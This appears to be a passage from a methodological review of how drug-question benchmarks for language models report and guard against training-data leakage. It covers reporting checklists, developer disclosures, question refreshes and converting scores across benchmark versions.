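- a margin of error that treats all questions on a drug as one group

The next table compares the three papers against this list. "Omitted" means that the item is missing from the paper's description of its benchmark and tests, although it may be in the paper's data files.

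| Item | ClinicBench | DrugPC | BioPulse-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and approval dates | Omitted | Unclear: names some drugs | Omitted |
| Date field | Stated: DrugBank release | Stated: FDA approval in 2024 | Stated: document publication |
| Exact model versions | Dated version for GPT-4 only | GPT-4o undated | GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini undated |
| Cutoffs and their source | Omitted | Llama 3.1 8B only, no source | One date for all four models, no source |
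| Test dates | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Label, search or tools | Unclear | Stated | Source text supplied; search not mentioned |
| Question writer and review | Stated, but not how many experts | Stated, but not how many reviewers | Stated, but extent of review unclear |
| Closed-book scores | Stated | Stated | Omitted |
| Guessing rate | 50% for the vaccine items only | Omitted | Omitted |
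| Leakage checks | Omitted | Newer drugs removed from fine-tuning data; no check of pre-training | Omitted |
| Uncertainty by drug | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

Because Liu and colleagues give no cutoffs, readers have to look them up. The version of GPT-4 they tested, GPT-4-0613, raises little concern because it dates from June 2023, four months before the first of the drugs appeared in DrugBank. But Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3 70B, which is inside the seven-month window, so leakage may have helped that model come within 1.4 points of GPT-4 on the pharmacology questions.

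How researchers access a model can matter as much as its name. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists three dated versions of GPT-4o and warns that a chatbot may switch between them without notice. Bhattarai and colleagues write only "GPT-4o". Their document window closed on February 1, 2025, after OpenAI had moved the model's cutoff in ChatGPT to June 2024. If they used ChatGPT, the training data could have included documents from nearly half of the window. If they used a dated version through OpenAI's API, the cutoff was still October 2023.

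*TxAgent* reports a variance of 9.96 for GPT-4o, which measures how much the score changed between the original questions and the versions with brand or generic names. A reader could mistake this for a margin of error, but that would have to show how much the score might change with a different set of drugs.

Papers could also report the share of test items that predate each model's cutoff. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* does this for a benchmark of journal articles. The share ranged from 5% for earlier models to 40.2% for some models with cutoffs in early 2025, and it was at least 24% for eight models.

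An earlier version of that paper, *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, describes a follow-up test in which those eight models completed the articles' abstracts. Their completions overlapped with the originals by about 13.5% on average, both for articles from before the cutoff and for later ones. The models had probably not memorized the abstracts word for word, but they could still have learned the findings.

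### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several groups have written reporting checklists for medical studies of language models. The most relevant here is MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues updated in 2025. Under this checklist, authors should report the training cutoff "when known" and disclose any overlap between the test data and the data used to train or adapt the model. If the test data came from the web, they should give the exact URLs and discuss whether the model may have been exposed to it.

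Authors who test a commercial model usually can't know whether its training data overlaps with their test, so they can meet this requirement by writing that overlap is possible. The checklist also refers to "test data", which authors could take to mean only the questions. A drug benchmark with unpublished questions might then appear to have no overlap, even if the drug's label was in the training data. Authors should therefore also report on the label and any earlier documents containing the answers.

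Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2024 guideline, researchers should report the model's last date of training and the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model and to evaluate it. Readers can use these dates to check directly whether the test is newer than the training data, but researchers can report the model's dates only if its developer has published them.

CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* summarizes CHART as calling for details of the model, the prompts and the reference answers, and for an archive of the responses. The archive would help researchers study leakage, because later readers could check the responses for figures that appear in a trial report but not in the label.

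Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues published a newer checklist in February 2026, in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. A group of 54 experts agreed on its 44 items, which include a section on dataset integrity. REFINE defines testing as a single final evaluation on unseen data, with no design choices based on the results. ClinicBench would not meet that definition because Liu and colleagues used 100 of the test items to choose their prompts.

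There is little sign so far that these checklists have changed what authors report. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology papers from November 2022 to December 2024. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version and 35.8% the date of access. They compared papers from before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024:

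| Item reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |

Only the drop in full prompts was statistically significant. But the later period covers just five months, and many of those authors had probably finished their work before the checklist came out. Suh and colleagues also did not record how many papers gave a training cutoff, which matters most for the 40.2% that used publicly available test data.

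### What developers could disclose

Only a model's developer can settle most questions about overlap between training and test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish overlap statistics, the training data or both whenever they report results on a public test. Of the 30 developers it examined, nine did so.

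Published contamination figures can be hard to compare. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and that Llama 2's developers reported significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. K2-Horizon's developers instead reported matches as a share of training documents, at most 0.026%. Even a share that small could include an entire benchmark, since all 3,168 DrugPC questions would fit in one document. Developers should therefore report the share of test questions affected, and the model's score with and without them.

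For a drug benchmark, disclosures should also cover labels and trial reports. The most useful would be:

- the date of the newest text from each major source, such as DailyMed and PubMed
- the dates of any text added in later training
- the number of training documents that mention a given drug under any of its names

A developer could offer the last of these as a search service that returns only counts, which would keep the training data private.

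### How quickly the questions age

Drugs approved in 2024 are no longer new for recent models. The table assumes that the FDA approved drugs at an even pace through the year:

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2024 approvals after the cutoff | Left after a three-month margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | All | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 | December 2023 | All | About three-quarters |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mid-2024 | About half | About a quarter |
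| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | None | None |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, whose cutoff is probably no earlier than GPT-5.2's. The models in BioStudyBench, including GPT-6 Astra, have stated cutoffs before July 2026. If a model's cutoff is the end of June 2026, even most of that year's approvals would be too old once the builder adds the margin.

DrugPC's questions had started to age before the paper came out in March 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash had its general release a month earlier, and its training data could already include about half of the drugs' labels. This problem will often arise when benchmark builders wait for a full year of approvals and then spend months on the questions.

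Answers can also become outdated, as the first dose of Kisunla did, so each question should name the date of its label.

Aged questions can still provide the older drugs for a comparison between two models with different cutoffs, or test how well a model reads a label with an altered fact.

### Ways to replace or protect questions

| Remedy | Effect on item leakage | Effect on source leakage | Main drawback |
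|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refreshes | New questions have not leaked yet | New labels have not leaked yet | Continual work |
| Dated versions | None | None | Old versions still age |
| Private questions | Prevent it while they stay secret | None | Outsiders can't check them |
| Release in a form that resists training | Makes it less likely | None | Most commercial models can't use the form |

Only refreshes address source leakage, and each new set still needs its own search for earlier sources.

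Bhattarai and colleagues designed BioPulse-QA for regular, partly automated updates, which they call "pulses". But if the software keeps selecting labels by publication date, each pulse will add revised labels for old drugs.

The number of approvals limits how often it makes sense to refresh the questions. At about four novel drugs a month, a completely new set every six months would contain only about 24 drugs and have a margin of error close to 7 points. A rolling window works better. Each quarter, the builder adds the dozen newest drugs and retires the dozen oldest, so the test always covers about a year of approvals. At 15 questions per drug, the builder writes 180 new questions a quarter.

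Every change to the benchmark should produce a new dated version with its own drug list, saved labels and answer key. Otherwise, two papers can report scores under the same benchmark name after testing different questions.

Someone has to keep the private questions and run the tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that this makes independent verification harder. A builder can reduce the problem by publishing half of the questions on each drug and keeping the other half private. Both halves then have the same exposure to the label, so a growing gap between them suggests item leakage. In an invented example, one model scores 60% on both halves at release. A year later, a new model scores 74% on the public half and 66% on the private half. The 8-point gap probably comes from item leakage. The 6-point gain on the private half could come from a more capable model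 or from the labels in its training data.

The same paper proposes a more ambitious solution, publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model processes a question, each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses to write its answer. Because training requires the tokens themselves, the builder would publish the keys and values instead of the question, along with one intermediate result for the last token. The answers would stay in plain text. The published numbers work only with the model that produced them, so evaluators would have to translate them for other models.

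This idea is interesting but has serious difficulties. Most commercial services accept text and images, not a model's internal numbers. The protection also looks weak, because a token's key and value in the first layer depend only on the token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the original model could compute them for its whole vocabulary and look up each token of the question. The method would stop a web crawler from collecting readable questions by accident, but an encrypted file would do the same with much less trouble.

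### Comparing scores across versions

A lower score on a newer version may only mean that its questions are harder. To check for this, the builder can keep a few downloadable models with cutoffs earlier than all the versions and run them on each new one. This works better than repeating some old questions in each new version, as exam boards do, because the repeated questions are the most likely to have leaked.

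Suppose a reference model scores 80% on the 2025 version and 74% on the 2026 version, with the label supplied both times. A new model scores 86% on the 2026 version. Adding the 6-point difference gives 92%, but the same method would put a model with 95% above 100%. Using odds, the share right divided by the share wrong, avoids this:

converted odds = new model's odds on 2026 × (reference odds on 2025 / reference odds on 2026)

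The odds are 6.14 for the new model, and 4 and 2.85 for the reference model. The converted odds are about 8.6, which corresponds to a score of 90%.

The conversion assumes that the new model's lead over the reference model would be about the same on the older drugs. If that lead varies between drugs with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version has 50 drugs, the converted score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The new model's 12-point lead on the 2026 version has a margin of 5.5 points, so a paper should report that lead first. Using several reference models also helps, since any one may do unusually badly on a particular version.

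### Wording the claim

Zhou and colleagues' claim of no potential leakage is too strong for any of these benchmarks. Bhattarai and colleagues similarly write that their date rule ensures "genuinely unseen material", but they concede in their limitations section that they can't fully rule out contamination, because biomedical knowledge builds up over decades and related concepts or phrasing may have been in the training data.

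That admission is correct, but it would apply to almost any benchmark and doesn't indicate how large the effect might be. Bhattarai and colleagues add that the documents were not part of "any known pretraining corpus", which is weak reassurance because none of the four models they tested has public training data.

A useful claim gives dates, counts and a limit on the possible effect. With invented numbers, it could read:

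> The benchmark has 480 questions from the original labels of 48 drugs that the FDA first approved between October 1, 2025 and September 30, 2026. The latest stated training cutoff among the tested models is June 30, 2025. Documents from before that cutoff contained the answers to 170 questions, which are scored separately. A search found no such document for the other 310 questions, but a second search, covering 40 of them, found documents that answered two. On the 310 questions, closed-book scores were 3 points higher when the questions named the drug than when they gave only its class, with a margin of error of 4 points. Leakage could therefore have added up to about 7 points. These results do not apply to models with later cutoffs.

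An abstract has less room but can still state the main limitation: "All labels are newer than the models' stated cutoffs. Some answers were public earlier, and on the remaining questions leakage could have added up to 7 points to closed-book scores."
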